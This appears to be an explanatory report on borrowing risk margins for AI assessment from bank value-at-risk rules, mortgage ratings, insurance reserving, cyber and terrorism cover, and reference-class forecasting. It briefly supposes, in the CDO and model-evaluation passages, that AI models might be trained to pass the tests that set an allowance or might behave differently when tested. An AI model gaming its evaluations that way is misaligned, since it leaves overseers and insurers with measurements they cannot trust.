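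The committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring a failing model roughly back to its 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss exceeded on 2% of days, so the multiplier should rise from 3 to about 3.4. By the same reasoning, ten exceptions (four times the expected number) should raise it by about a third, to 4.

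If losses exceed a forecast four times as often as expected, the forecast is therefore not necessarily too small by a factor of 4, because the size of the error depends on the shape of the distribution. With a Pareto tail of index 3, the same ten exceptions would require a multiplier of about 4.8. The committee acknowledged that "fat tails" could call for larger increases and said this concern had influenced the figures it chose. Even a bank with no exceptions needed three times its value at risk, so most of the allowance applied before any forecast failed.

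The test also assumes that exceptions are independent. A contributor to *Panel Discussion*, a set of comments on the new rules, cited this assumption as one of the test's difficulties. If markets suddenly become more volatile, ten exceptions can come from one cause. The committee accepted that a supervisor might then ask for a quick update to the model instead of a higher multiplier, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

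The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision now lists the 1996 framework as superseded. Its later rules base capital on *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. They still count exceptions to value at risk, and the multiplier starts at 1.5 and rises to 2 if there are ten or more exceptions in a year. An AI developer could use a similar rule for small failures its agents have every day, but not for failures expected once in 1,000 years.

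### Predicted and actual defaults on mortgage securities

Before 2007, lenders sold thousands of mortgages at a time to companies that pooled them and issued securities in layers, or *tranches*. The bottom tranche took the first losses, and the top one, usually rated AAA, lost money only after the others had lost everything. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) could repeat the process by buying tranches, often rated around BBB, from many pools and dividing the income into new tranches. Most of the new securities could then be rated AAA.

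Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* popularised a comparison of the ratings with actual defaults. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the main rating agencies, had put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% defaulted, roughly 230 times the predicted rate. Other figures are very different from this factor of 230, which an assessor might want to borrow as an example of extreme overconfidence.

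*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the default rates S&P assumed in its model of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with actual defaults on subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to riskier borrowers) issued from 2005 to 2007. The actual defaults are for the securities that went into CDOs, not the CDOs themselves.

| Original rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual default rate by July 2009 | Factor |
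|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A+ | 0.061% | 20.96% | 344 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The securities were about 1.5 to 4.5 years old, so the comparison with a three-year rate is rough. But the factor ranges from 12.5 to 344 for one agency's assumptions about one type of security. It is smallest for the top grade because the lower tranches absorbed most of the losses.

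The number of CDOs that defaulted depends on the definition of "default". IFR's *The road to credibility* reports that 328 of 730 American CDOs of this type, or 45%, had an "event of default". MacKenzie explains that this typically happens when the value of a CDO's assets falls below the face value of its top tranches. Investors in those tranches may have received every payment so far, but they would probably lose money later.

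IFR also reports a much lower figure from S&P, which found that 0.7% of all AAA-rated structured securities worldwide had defaulted in 30 years. That average includes decades without a crisis and many securities with no connection to American housing. Heitfield (2017) gives a figure close to 28%, but for downgrades rather than defaults. S&P had lowered the ratings of 27% by value of the AAA mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. None of these counts matches Silver's 28%, so an assessor should find out which securities and events Silver's figure covers before using the factor of 230.

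### A correlation borrowed from corporate bonds

The ratings depended on the chance that many securities would default together. In a simple version of the agencies' model, each security has a score

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i,$$

where $M$ is a shock to the whole housing market, $e_i$ is luck specific to that security, and $\rho$ is the correlation between securities. Both $M$ and $e_i$ follow a standard normal distribution. A security defaults if its score falls below a level $c$, chosen to give each one a default probability of $p$. In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, and more than half the securities default when $\sqrt{\rho}\,M$ is below $c$. The probability of this is

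$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each security has a 5% chance of default, $P$ is 0.13% at a correlation of 0.3, 1% at 0.5 and 3.3% at 0.8. The risk to a tranche that loses money only when half the pool defaults therefore rises about 25-fold between the lowest and highest correlations, even though no individual security has become riskier.

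S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities. These securities had defaulted too rarely to give a reliable estimate of the correlation, and one of MacKenzie's interviewees said that S&P had carried over the figure it used for companies in the same industry. S&P also derived its model's default probabilities by scaling those of corporate bonds, which had a longer record.

A correlation of 0.3 looked cautious at the time, because losses on pairs of American mortgage pools had an average correlation of only 0.06 from 1995 to 2002. Relying on the mortgages' own record would have produced an even worse estimate. That record contained no nationwide fall in house prices, and when one came, pools in different states lost money together.

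The comparison with corporate bonds was also misleading because mortgage pools start out diversified. Combining bonds from many companies dilutes the risk from any one company being badly run. A mortgage pool already holds loans from across the country, so most of its remaining risk is national, and combining many such pools does little to reduce it. The agencies had separate teams for mortgage securities and CDOs, and each team gave credit for diversification.

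Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried modelling the mortgages underneath the securities and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up because their method was simple and the securities weren't their responsibility. For CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs, a single team analysed the underlying debts, and that market stayed much smaller. Someone borrowing a correlation for AI failures could likewise check what the systems share, such as a base model or a cloud provider, before treating several products as separate risks.

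### Securities designed around the rating model

S&P released the model with the 0.3 correlation in November 2001, when subprime mortgage securities typically made up only 30% to 40% of the assets in such a CDO. By 2004 they commonly made up three-quarters or more, because issuers had found that they could buy BBB tranches cheaply, combine them and sell most of the result as AAA. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made the CDOs built from these tranches unprofitable, so the low figure encouraged issuers to build the CDOs for which it was least accurate.

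This also removed a check on the mortgages. Specialist investors had traditionally bought the BBB tranches and examined the loans, but by 2005 or 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of these tranches. Some CDO managers tried to avoid poor lenders, but they earned fees only if they completed the deal, and demand exceeded supply. Lenders could sell almost any mortgage, so their standards fell. A default record from the 1990s therefore covered loans made under stricter conditions than the new ones.

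People still disagree about how much of the failure was honest error. In *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption*, mathbabe (2012) rejects Silver's view that a few inaccurate models caused the crisis. Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDO notes met only the agency's standard for AA. If the agency had followed its model and standards, the notes would have been rated BBB on average.

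*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that securities rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that some issuers shopped for the best rating. But more than 80% had ratings from at least two agencies, and the paper lists overreliance on models that missed economy-wide correlation among the main causes. MacKenzie also doubts that looser standards explain most of the error, because the share of a typical subprime security rated below AAA fell only from about 24% to 19%. Rating shopping and model error are compatible explanations, since issuers had more to gain from a generous rating when the model was already wrong.

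A factor taken from these ratings therefore reflects a mistaken correlation, commercial pressure and issuers' efforts to exploit the rating model. It would be too high for an AI assessment that nobody has tried to exploit, but it could be too low if developers train their models to pass the tests that determine the allowance, or if the models behave differently when tested.

### Risk created by reactions to a measure

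A measure can also change the risk when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses London's Millennium Bridge as an example. Engineers had reason to think that thousands of people walking at random would not step in time. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at once, which pushed it further. In tests, the movement increased only slightly with up to 156 pedestrians, then rose sharply with ten more.

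Value at risk can have the same effect. When prices fall, the measure rises, and banks near their limits have to sell. If many banks hold similar investments and use similar models, their sales push prices down further. In the simplest case, suppose that every 1% fall in prices forces sales that cause a further fall of $b$%. An initial fall of $s$ becomes

$$s\,(1 + b + b^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-b}.$$

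If $b$ is 0.3, a 5% fall becomes about 7%. If three times as many banks adopt the same rule and $b$ rises to 0.9, the same 5% fall becomes 50%. The larger fall would be hard to predict from losses recorded before the rule spread.

Something similar happened in the stock-market crash of October 1987. Many American funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that automatically sells shares as prices fall. Danielsson and Shin cite an estimate that about $100 billion, or about 3% of the market's value, formally followed this strategy. Prices fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under the strategy, funds should have sold about $12 billion in response, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had a lot to sell when the market opened on Monday.

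Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where past spins reveal the odds because bets don't affect the wheel. This view works well enough when traders have varied opinions and strategies, but they think markets in a crisis are more like poker. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) formalizes the idea by looking for a level of perceived risk that matches the actual risk once traders react to it. In a related model by Danielsson, Zigrand and Shin, risk regulation lowers prices and makes them more volatile, especially in a crisis.

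A margin based on a stress test should therefore include other people's reactions to the shock. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators suspended this test for several weeks, because enforcing it while prices were falling could have forced insurers to sell shares and deepen the fall.

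## How insurers price risks that have no claims history

An insurer selling a new kind of policy has to set a price before anyone has made a claim. It usually bases that price on older lines of business, and public records in the United States show some examples of this. European and British insurers must also set money aside for kinds of claim that do not appear in their records, even in lines they have sold for decades.

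### Events not in data

Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, requires the money an insurer sets aside for claims to include the probability-weighted average of all possible future payments. Britain kept this requirement after leaving the EU. An average projected from past claims is usually too low because it leaves out events that have not happened yet.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvency II* (2024) tells British insurers to allow for "events not in data". The regulator prefers this term to "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme or rare. For example, a ten-year record has a 50% chance of missing an event that happens once in 15 years on average. An insurer that deletes unusual claims from its data must still allow for similar claims in future, unless it can show that they are impossible.

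The statement repeats a warning from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvency II* (2014) that a simple percentage uplift "without justification" is not an adequate method. The regulator also does not accept an assumption in an insurer's own risk model just because it is the industry standard. By that test, a developer that multiplied its known risk by five because NASA's table suggests a margin ratio of 4 would have to show why that ratio suits its own system.

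*Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) defines this allowance as the amount needed to bring an insurer's existing estimate to an average over all possible outcomes. The paper notes that the allowance can be negative, because a future court ruling might go in the insurer's favour. The allowance is part of the estimate, and insurers hold separate capital for unusually bad years.

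The right allowance therefore depends on what the estimate already covers. Dreksler and colleagues imagine two insurers facing the same lawsuit. One bases its estimate only on past claims, so its allowance has to include the lawsuit. The other needs a smaller allowance because its estimate already includes the lawsuit. Partly for this reason, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that insurers can safely compare their percentages, and they knew of no reliable benchmark.

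### Estimating the missing part of a distribution

In guidance that Dreksler and colleagues reproduce, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, suggested several ways to calculate the allowance. One is to look back over 30 or 40 years at claims such as those for asbestos and pollution. If three such events happened in 30 years and each cost 20% of a year's reserves, the allowance would be 2%. Another is to list possible events, such as a tsunami in Florida or harm from nanotechnology, and estimate the probability and cost of each. But Lloyd's considered it almost impossible to choose realistic figures for such events, and no list could be complete.

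Lloyd's encouraged a third method, which treats past claims as a distribution with its worst outcomes cut off. The actuary chooses a distribution for total claims and assumes that the existing estimate reflects only outcomes below a cut-off, such as the 95th percentile. The allowance is the average of the whole distribution minus the average of the part below the cut-off.

Suppose total claims follow a log-normal distribution, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of their logarithm. If the estimate reflects only the lowest share $p$ of outcomes, the actuary multiplies it by

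$$\frac{p}{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sigma\right)},$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For an insurer with an estimate of £100 million and total claims whose standard deviation is 30% of their average, $\sigma$ is 0.294 and the formula gives these allowances:

| Worst outcomes missing from the estimate | Allowance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | £0.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | £1.1 million |
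| 1 in 20 | £4.2 million |
| 1 in 10 | £7.3 million |

The allowance varies twelvefold depending on a cut-off that the insurer can't observe. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually very little evidence for choosing it. In practice the actuary also has to estimate $\sigma$ from data that don't include the worst outcomes, which tends to make the allowance too small.

*'ENID Loading'* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016) gives Lloyd's indicative results as 3% to 5%. Kirk, who had worked on the guidance, recalls initially thinking that "surely it can't be a big number". Lloyd's later said that insurers should not use its figures as benchmarks.

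The guidance suggested that actuaries might foresee outcomes as bad as 1 in 200, but Kirk and Krvavych calculate that this would justify an allowance for unforeseen outcomes of no more than 0.75% for typical reserves. With a standard deviation of 15%, an allowance of 3% implies that the actuary can foresee outcomes only as bad as 1 in 12, and an allowance of 5% only as bad as 1 in 8. Kirk and Krvavych still conclude that Lloyd's original figures were sensible. Their conclusion is defensible if an insurer's good data go back only about a decade, but then the insurer should say so and not claim to foresee a 1-in-200 outcome.

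The choice of curve can matter more than the cut-off. If total claims followed a Pareto distribution, an insurer whose data omitted the worst 1 in 200 outcomes would need an allowance of about 20% with a tail index of 1.5, but about 70% with an index of 1.2. An AI developer using this method would have to borrow both the curve and the cut-off.

An allowance of 3% to 5% is a margin ratio of 0.03 to 0.05, about a hundredth of NASA's typical ratio for new systems. The ratio is low partly because insurers apply the allowance to established businesses with many past claims. They also only need to consider policies they have already agreed to sell, which for annual policies can mean looking about 13 months ahead for new events. The method assumes that losses missing from the record lie on the same curve as the recorded ones, so a new cause of loss that changes the whole curve can make the allowance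 far too small.

The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that recent data on liability insurance may contain few disasters that lead to claims on many policies at once, so an insurer that relies on those data will underestimate how closely its policies' losses are connected. The regulator also warns that a model bought to estimate earthquake losses may leave out the tsunamis that earthquakes cause.

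### Cyber prices borrowed from other insurance

Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with almost no claims to learn from. In *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, Woods and Wolff quote Ty Sagalow, who worked on early policies at the American insurer AIG. His team compared an attack that shut down a company's website with a fire. They assumed the company could prove its lost income as it would after a fire, then asked technology executives how often such attacks would happen and how long recovery would take, compared with fires. Sagalow called the result "a complete guess".

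The guess was profitable. AIG reportedly made $100 million in sales around the turn of the century and had a *loss ratio* (the cost of claims, including handling them, divided by premiums) of 11%. A low ratio can mean that the insurer overestimated the risk or that a rare, expensive event has not happened yet.

American insurers selling approved ("admitted") products file their wordings and prices with state regulators, so outsiders can see how they justified later prices. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected more than 180 sets of filings from 2007 to 2017, including 96 rate schedules, from New York, Pennsylvania, California and large insurers. They added filings until new ones stopped producing new themes. This is a good way to find the range of methods in use, but it does not show what share of insurers used each one.

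One insurer took the *loss trend* for its cyber insurance, the expected change in claims over time, from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage assets such as employee pension plans against claims of mismanagement. Using this trend assumes that the cost of cyberattacks will grow at the same pace as the cost of those claims, and there is no obvious reason to expect this.

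In another filing, the insurer took its limit factors, which set how much more a customer pays for a higher maximum payout, from professional liability insurance. Limit factors depend on how common large claims are compared with small ones, so the insurer was in effect assuming a similar mix of claim sizes for the risk it was pricing. In a third filing, the insurer based its starting prices on its existing rates for professional errors and internet liability.

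Some insurers set prices by studying their main competitors' rates, which Romanosky and colleagues describe as using "someone else's guess". If five insurers copy a sixth, their similar prices reflect only one estimate. An AI developer could likewise mistakenly count several companies' risk estimates as independent evidence when they all came from one original estimate.

Many cyber insurance policies used a very simple flat rate, according to a summary of a study quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017). In one such filing, the insurer assumed that 0.2% of customers a year would claim for a computer attack, at an average cost of $49,800. The expected loss was therefore $99.60 per customer. The insurer charged $153, so that expected claims would be 65% of the premium, leaving a load of 35%. That load would not cover a doubling of the claim rate to 0.4%, which would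 bring claims to 130% of the premium.

Other insurers adjusted a base price for the customer's size, industry and security. In one example, a customer's answers about its security policy could multiply the premium by between 0.8 and 1.2, so the best answers led to a premium a third lower than the worst. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that insurers did not appear to have advanced methods for assessing a customer's risk.

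One schedule has limit factors of 1 for a $1 million limit, 2.987 for $5 million and 8.925 for $25 million. All its factors match a formula, the limit in millions raised to the power of 0.68. If the factors reflected only expected claims, they would imply a tail index of 0.32, which means a much heavier tail than the indices of 0.6 to 0.7 that researchers have published for cyber losses. Insurers may also add a charge for the uncertainty of large claims, so they need not have believed the tail was that heavy. But the factors fit the formula so exactly that they look like a rule of thumb rather than a summary of actual claims.

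### What happened when ransomware claims arrived

For years, the borrowed prices seemed more than high enough. Woods and Wolff quote an insurer that reported no claims over three years, and they say the shortage of claims made insurers more optimistic. More insurers entered the market, and customers chose the ones with the shortest questionnaires and fewest security requirements. This competition left insurers knowing less about their customers' risk.

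From 2018, criminals increasingly used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware affected businesses of all sizes, whereas lawsuits over stolen data had mainly affected large companies. The table below gives the median and range of the loss ratios that Woods and Wolff list for 14 or 15 large American cyber insurers in each year.

| Year | Median loss ratio | Range |
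|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25% | 7% to 63% |
| 2019 | 33% | 17% to 87% |
| 2020 | 57% | 23% to 114% |
| 2021 | 73% | 9% to 131% |
| 2022 | 51% | 13% to 95% |

Woods and Wolff themselves give slightly different medians, 23.4% for 2018 and 76.9% for 2021. The loss ratio roughly tripled in three years on either set of figures. That increase understates how much the risk grew, because insurers had raised prices sharply by early 2021. If the price of the same cover had risen by half, for example, a tripled loss ratio would mean that claims per customer had risen to about 4.5 times their earlier level.

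This increase is close to NASA's factor of 5 for the Shuttle, but it has a different cause. The Shuttle's faults were there from the first flight, whereas the cyber insurers' early records may have been accurate for the crimes of the time. Criminals then changed what they did, so a longer record from before 2018 would only have made an insurer more confident in the old rate.

Most insurers failed to predict the surge, and the price increases that followed also relied on judgement. One insurer told researchers that it had overhauled its approach to ransomware based on "my understanding and not from real data". The median loss ratio fell in 2022, but Woods and Wolff could not tell whether it fell because of insurers' new security requirements or because events such as the war in Ukraine had disrupted the criminals.

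Even in the worst year, the median cyber insurer collected more in premiums than it paid in claims, though some did not, and all had other expenses. Large early profit margins helped insurers survive, as did their ability to reprice annual policies, cap each payout and pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which were taking 46% of cyber premiums by January 2021. The insurers' survival is therefore weak evidence that their borrowed estimates were good.

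American insurers now have their own record of cyber claims. Annual filings have included claims, losses, premiums and the number of policies in force, according to the association of state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2025). The number of policies measures exposure only roughly, because one policy may cover a small shop and another a multinational.

### Prices that fall while claims rise

Insurers' prices depend on how many insurers are competing as well as on the risk, so an AI developer that uses them to estimate risk may misjudge it. RT Specialty (2025), an insurance broker, reports that cyber rates were falling by about 4% to 6% from April to September 2024, even though claims were still increasing. It attributed the fall to competition and the amount of money available to back policies. Insurers had also relaxed security requirements that they had treated as essential 18 months earlier.

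The decline then slowed, and RT Specialty's *U.S. Professional & Executive Liability Insurance Market Report* (2026) shows monthly rate changes between −1.6% and +0.6% for April to December 2025. A broker has an interest in how customers see the market, but little reason to invent a mismatch between prices and claims. Anyone who used 2024 prices to measure cyber risk would have concluded that the risk was falling.

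Prices are even less informative about an attack that hits thousands of customers at once. Insurers buy models of such events from a few specialist companies. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance*, interviewed five people with experience at these companies. One of the main themes was the lack of past events to learn from. He cites a count of only 16 systemic cyber events since 1999, with total economic losses of about $260 billion, adjusted for inflation. In one scenario from Lloyd's, an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion, about 13 times that total.

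The scenario could still be realistic. Johansmeyer points out that critics who call the models unreliable have also offered little evidence. Nobody can measure the models' forecast error until a much larger attack happens.

Some insurers reduce their need for claims data by paying a fixed sum when a defined event happens, such as an outage at a named cloud provider. Woods and Wolff describe one company, Parametrix, that continuously checks whether the main providers' services are working, so it can measure how often outages occur without waiting for claims. An insurer could offer similar cover for an AI service that goes offline. The customer still bears any loss above the fixed sum, so such cover removes uncertainty for the insurer without reducing the total harm.

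### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American commercial property insurers generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then largely stopped covering terrorism, and most states allowed insurers to exclude it from commercial policies.

Past losses were little help in pricing terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the record contained nothing like them and terrorists can switch to less protected targets. Within about a year, companies that modelled hurricanes and earthquakes released terrorism models. Engineers could calculate the damage a bomb of a given size would do to a particular building, but the probability of an attack came largely from panels of security experts, so the estimates of damage were reasonably firm and those of frequency were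 much weaker.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers and committed the government to paying part of very large losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80% of losses above that if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. Neither insurers nor the government have to pay for losses beyond a total of $100 billion a year.

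Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums has $700 million of losses in a large attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million. Britain had created its own scheme in 1993, after IRA bombings in London. Insurers there pass terrorism risk to Pool Re, a shared reinsurer with a Treasury guarantee.

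The American government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of terrorism losses, though it can recover some of the money later through a charge on policies. Premiums for terrorism cover therefore leave out most of the cost of the largest attacks, and an AI developer that used them to measure total risk would set its allowance far too low. Congress chose the scheme's 20% deductible, 80% federal share and $100 billion cap to keep insurance available and limit what taxpayers would pay, so these figures aren't estimates of the risk either.

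### AI exclusions and AI policies

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies too. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for much of the American insurance industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers American businesses against claims for injury and damage. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

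An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects heavy losses, because it has no basis for an estimate, or because it wants to sell the cover separately, so an exclusion does not show how large the insurer thinks the risk is. Policies without an exclusion can cover AI losses that insurers did not allow for when setting prices. Insurers had the same problem with "silent cyber", the cover for cyberattacks in older policies that did not mention them.

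A few companies price AI risk directly, mostly by examining the system they are insuring. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has covered AI performance since 2018. It assesses how reliably a model does its task and pays if the model falls short of what its seller guaranteed. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, also evaluates a model before covering it against failures such as a drop in performance. AIUC, a start-up, tests AI agents against its own safety and security standard and links insurance to the results.

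Testudo draws on records of lawsuits over generative AI, so of the four it comes closest to using a claims history. But the records include weak cases that will cost little, omit harms that nobody has sued over, and don't measure exposure.

A performance test can measure a model's error rate precisely, but that covers only part of the insurer's risk. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 2,000 test cases, or 5%, and the policy pays if its error rate in use exceeds 10%. The test's margin of error is only about one percentage point. If customers' cases resembled the test cases, the error rate over thousands of uses would almost never exceed 10%, so the insurer would almost never pay. Nearly all the expected claims therefore come from the chance that customers use the model differently or that the model changes. The test doesn't measure that chance, so the insurer still has to borrow an estimate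 or rely on judgement.

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, criticised model evaluations as underwriting evidence in June 2026. The criticism is reasonable, because an evaluation measures what a model does under set conditions, while an insurer needs to know how often its customers will have losses and how large they will be. Losses also vary with the customer, as in Xu and colleagues' simulations, and a model may behave differently when tested. Still, an insurer can use an evaluation to help compare two models doing the same job, even if it can't use one to set the overall price.

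Outsiders can't check how these companies turn their evidence into a price. Lloyd's insurers usually sell specialist cover in the United States as "surplus lines", which are generally exempt from the rate filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied. The companies describe what they assess but do not publish full pricing formulas. Their prices could be based on careful measurement, on rates from cyber or professional liability insurance, or on both.

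## Tests of whether analogies improve forecasts

Cyber insurers borrowed prices from other lines of insurance, but nobody recorded what they would have charged otherwise, so we can't tell from their results whether the borrowing helped. Researchers have compared forecasts made with and without past cases in other areas, including the outcomes of disputes, political events and the cost of railways. The forecasts that used past cases were usually somewhat better.

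### Listing similar conflicts first

A common mistake in forecasting by analogy is to stop searching after finding one analogy that fits. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) illustrates this with the approval of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. American officials relied on the record of Milford Haven, a Welsh oil port they considered the most comparable site. Two critics later observed that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

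Green and Armstrong tested a more thorough procedure on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay claim and a dispute between two countries over a dam. Each expert read a short description, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts just chose an outcome. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to the closest one on the list. Green and Armstrong used the outcome matched to the most similar conflict as that expert's forecast.

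These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for guessing. The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but about three-quarters of the net gain came from two conflicts, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport, and the average gain in the other six was about 5 percentage points.

Experts who thought of at least two similar cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one and 34% for those who thought of none. Comparing several cases may help, or people who know many cases may be better forecasters anyway. The experiment can't show which, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted experts who could not think of an analogy as unaided. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they were recruiting people for their expertise, but it would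 have made the two groups more comparable.

In 22 cases, experts listed their analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about overriding loss histories on instinct when setting an allowance. Confidence is not a good reason to override them either. In a companion study of unaided experts, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

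The procedure does not protect against a badly chosen set of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", screening possible analogies against a set of criteria. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling the target an alarm encourages people to list past scares. Someone who called it a hazard backed by a powerful industry would probably list asbestos and tobacco, and could reach the opposite forecast by following the same steps.

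### An hour of training in base rates

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, ran a larger and better controlled test in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The American government sponsored the tournaments, and participants answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Each year, the team randomly assigned several hundred volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training covered how often similar events had happened before (*comparison classes*), averaging, statistical models and common biases.

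The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives a 50% probability on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first year, the control group averaged 0.42 and the trained group 0.38. On yes-or-no questions, this difference is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 54% to 56% every time. Training improved scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years.

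This is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that it worked because of comparison classes. In the first year, the team instead taught a third group to test assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. That group improved by 11%, slightly more than the group that learned about comparison classes.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in each written explanation. They ticked comparison classes for 580 of about 6,700 explanations. Scores are relative to other forecasts on the same question, and lower is better. The average score was 0.17 for forecasts with comparison classes ticked, 0.37 for those with no box ticked and 0.49 for the control group. Of the ten principles, only comparison classes had a statistically significant association with better accuracy.

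But forecasters chose when to tick the box, so the difference may partly reflect who used comparison classes and when. Explanations that cited a review of past mistakes had by far the worst average, 1.04, probably because people review their mistakes after a bad forecast. The researchers warned against concluding that the other principles played no role.

### How to read an uplift from past overruns

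In the 1970s, a team that included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was designing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague about similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

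*Reference-class forecasting* turns this kind of comparison into a budget. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, developed it for transport. A planner applies it as follows:

1. Collect finished projects of the same type, with the cost that planners estimated when they decided to build.
2. Divide each final cost by its estimate, after removing inflation, and subtract 1 to get the overrun.
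3. Sort the overruns from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable chance of going over budget, such as 20%.
5. Find the overrun that only this share of past projects exceeded. This is the *uplift*.
6. Increase the new project's estimate by that percentage.

If $F(u)$ is the share of past projects with an overrun of at most $u$, and the planner wants to stay within budget with probability $c$, then an estimate $E$ becomes

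$$\text{budget} = E\,(1 + F^{-1}(c)).$$

Suppose ten past projects had overruns of −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 45% and 90%. Eight were at or below 30%, so an 80% chance of staying within budget requires an uplift of 30%. An uplift equal to the average overrun, 23.5%, would have covered only six. An uplift therefore includes whatever protection the planner has chosen on top of a best estimate of the missing cost, whereas NASA's margin for unforeseen risk is the best estimate alone.

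British transport guidance from 2004 gives these uplifts:

| Chance of staying within budget | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 60% | 24% | 45% | 26% |
| 70% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| 80% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 90% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

A motorway with an estimate of £100 million would need a budget of £132 million for an 80% chance of staying within it. Bridges and tunnels need a much smaller increase than rail for a 50% chance but a larger one for a 90% chance, because a few of them had very large overruns. A forecaster who used only the typical overrun would miss this difference.

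The Treasury's general guidance, which covers other public projects, gives a range of uplifts for each project type, up to 24% for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects, which include software. Planners start at the top of the range and reduce the uplift as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. This is reasonable if somebody checks their claims, but otherwise an optimistic planner can persuade others to remove the allowance.

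### Edinburgh's trams and other field results

The first practical use was on Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2, as Flyvbjerg describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

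Edinburgh never built Line 2 in that form, so nobody can compare those figures with a final cost. The city instead combined parts of two planned lines, with a budget of £545 million. The line opened in 2014, about three years late, cost about £776 million, and stopped well short of its intended terminus at Newhaven. The 42% overrun is close to the 44.7% average for rail that Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) takes from Flyvbjerg's data. The budget was about as inaccurate as a typical rail estimate, even though the planners knew about optimism bias and had guidance on how to correct it.

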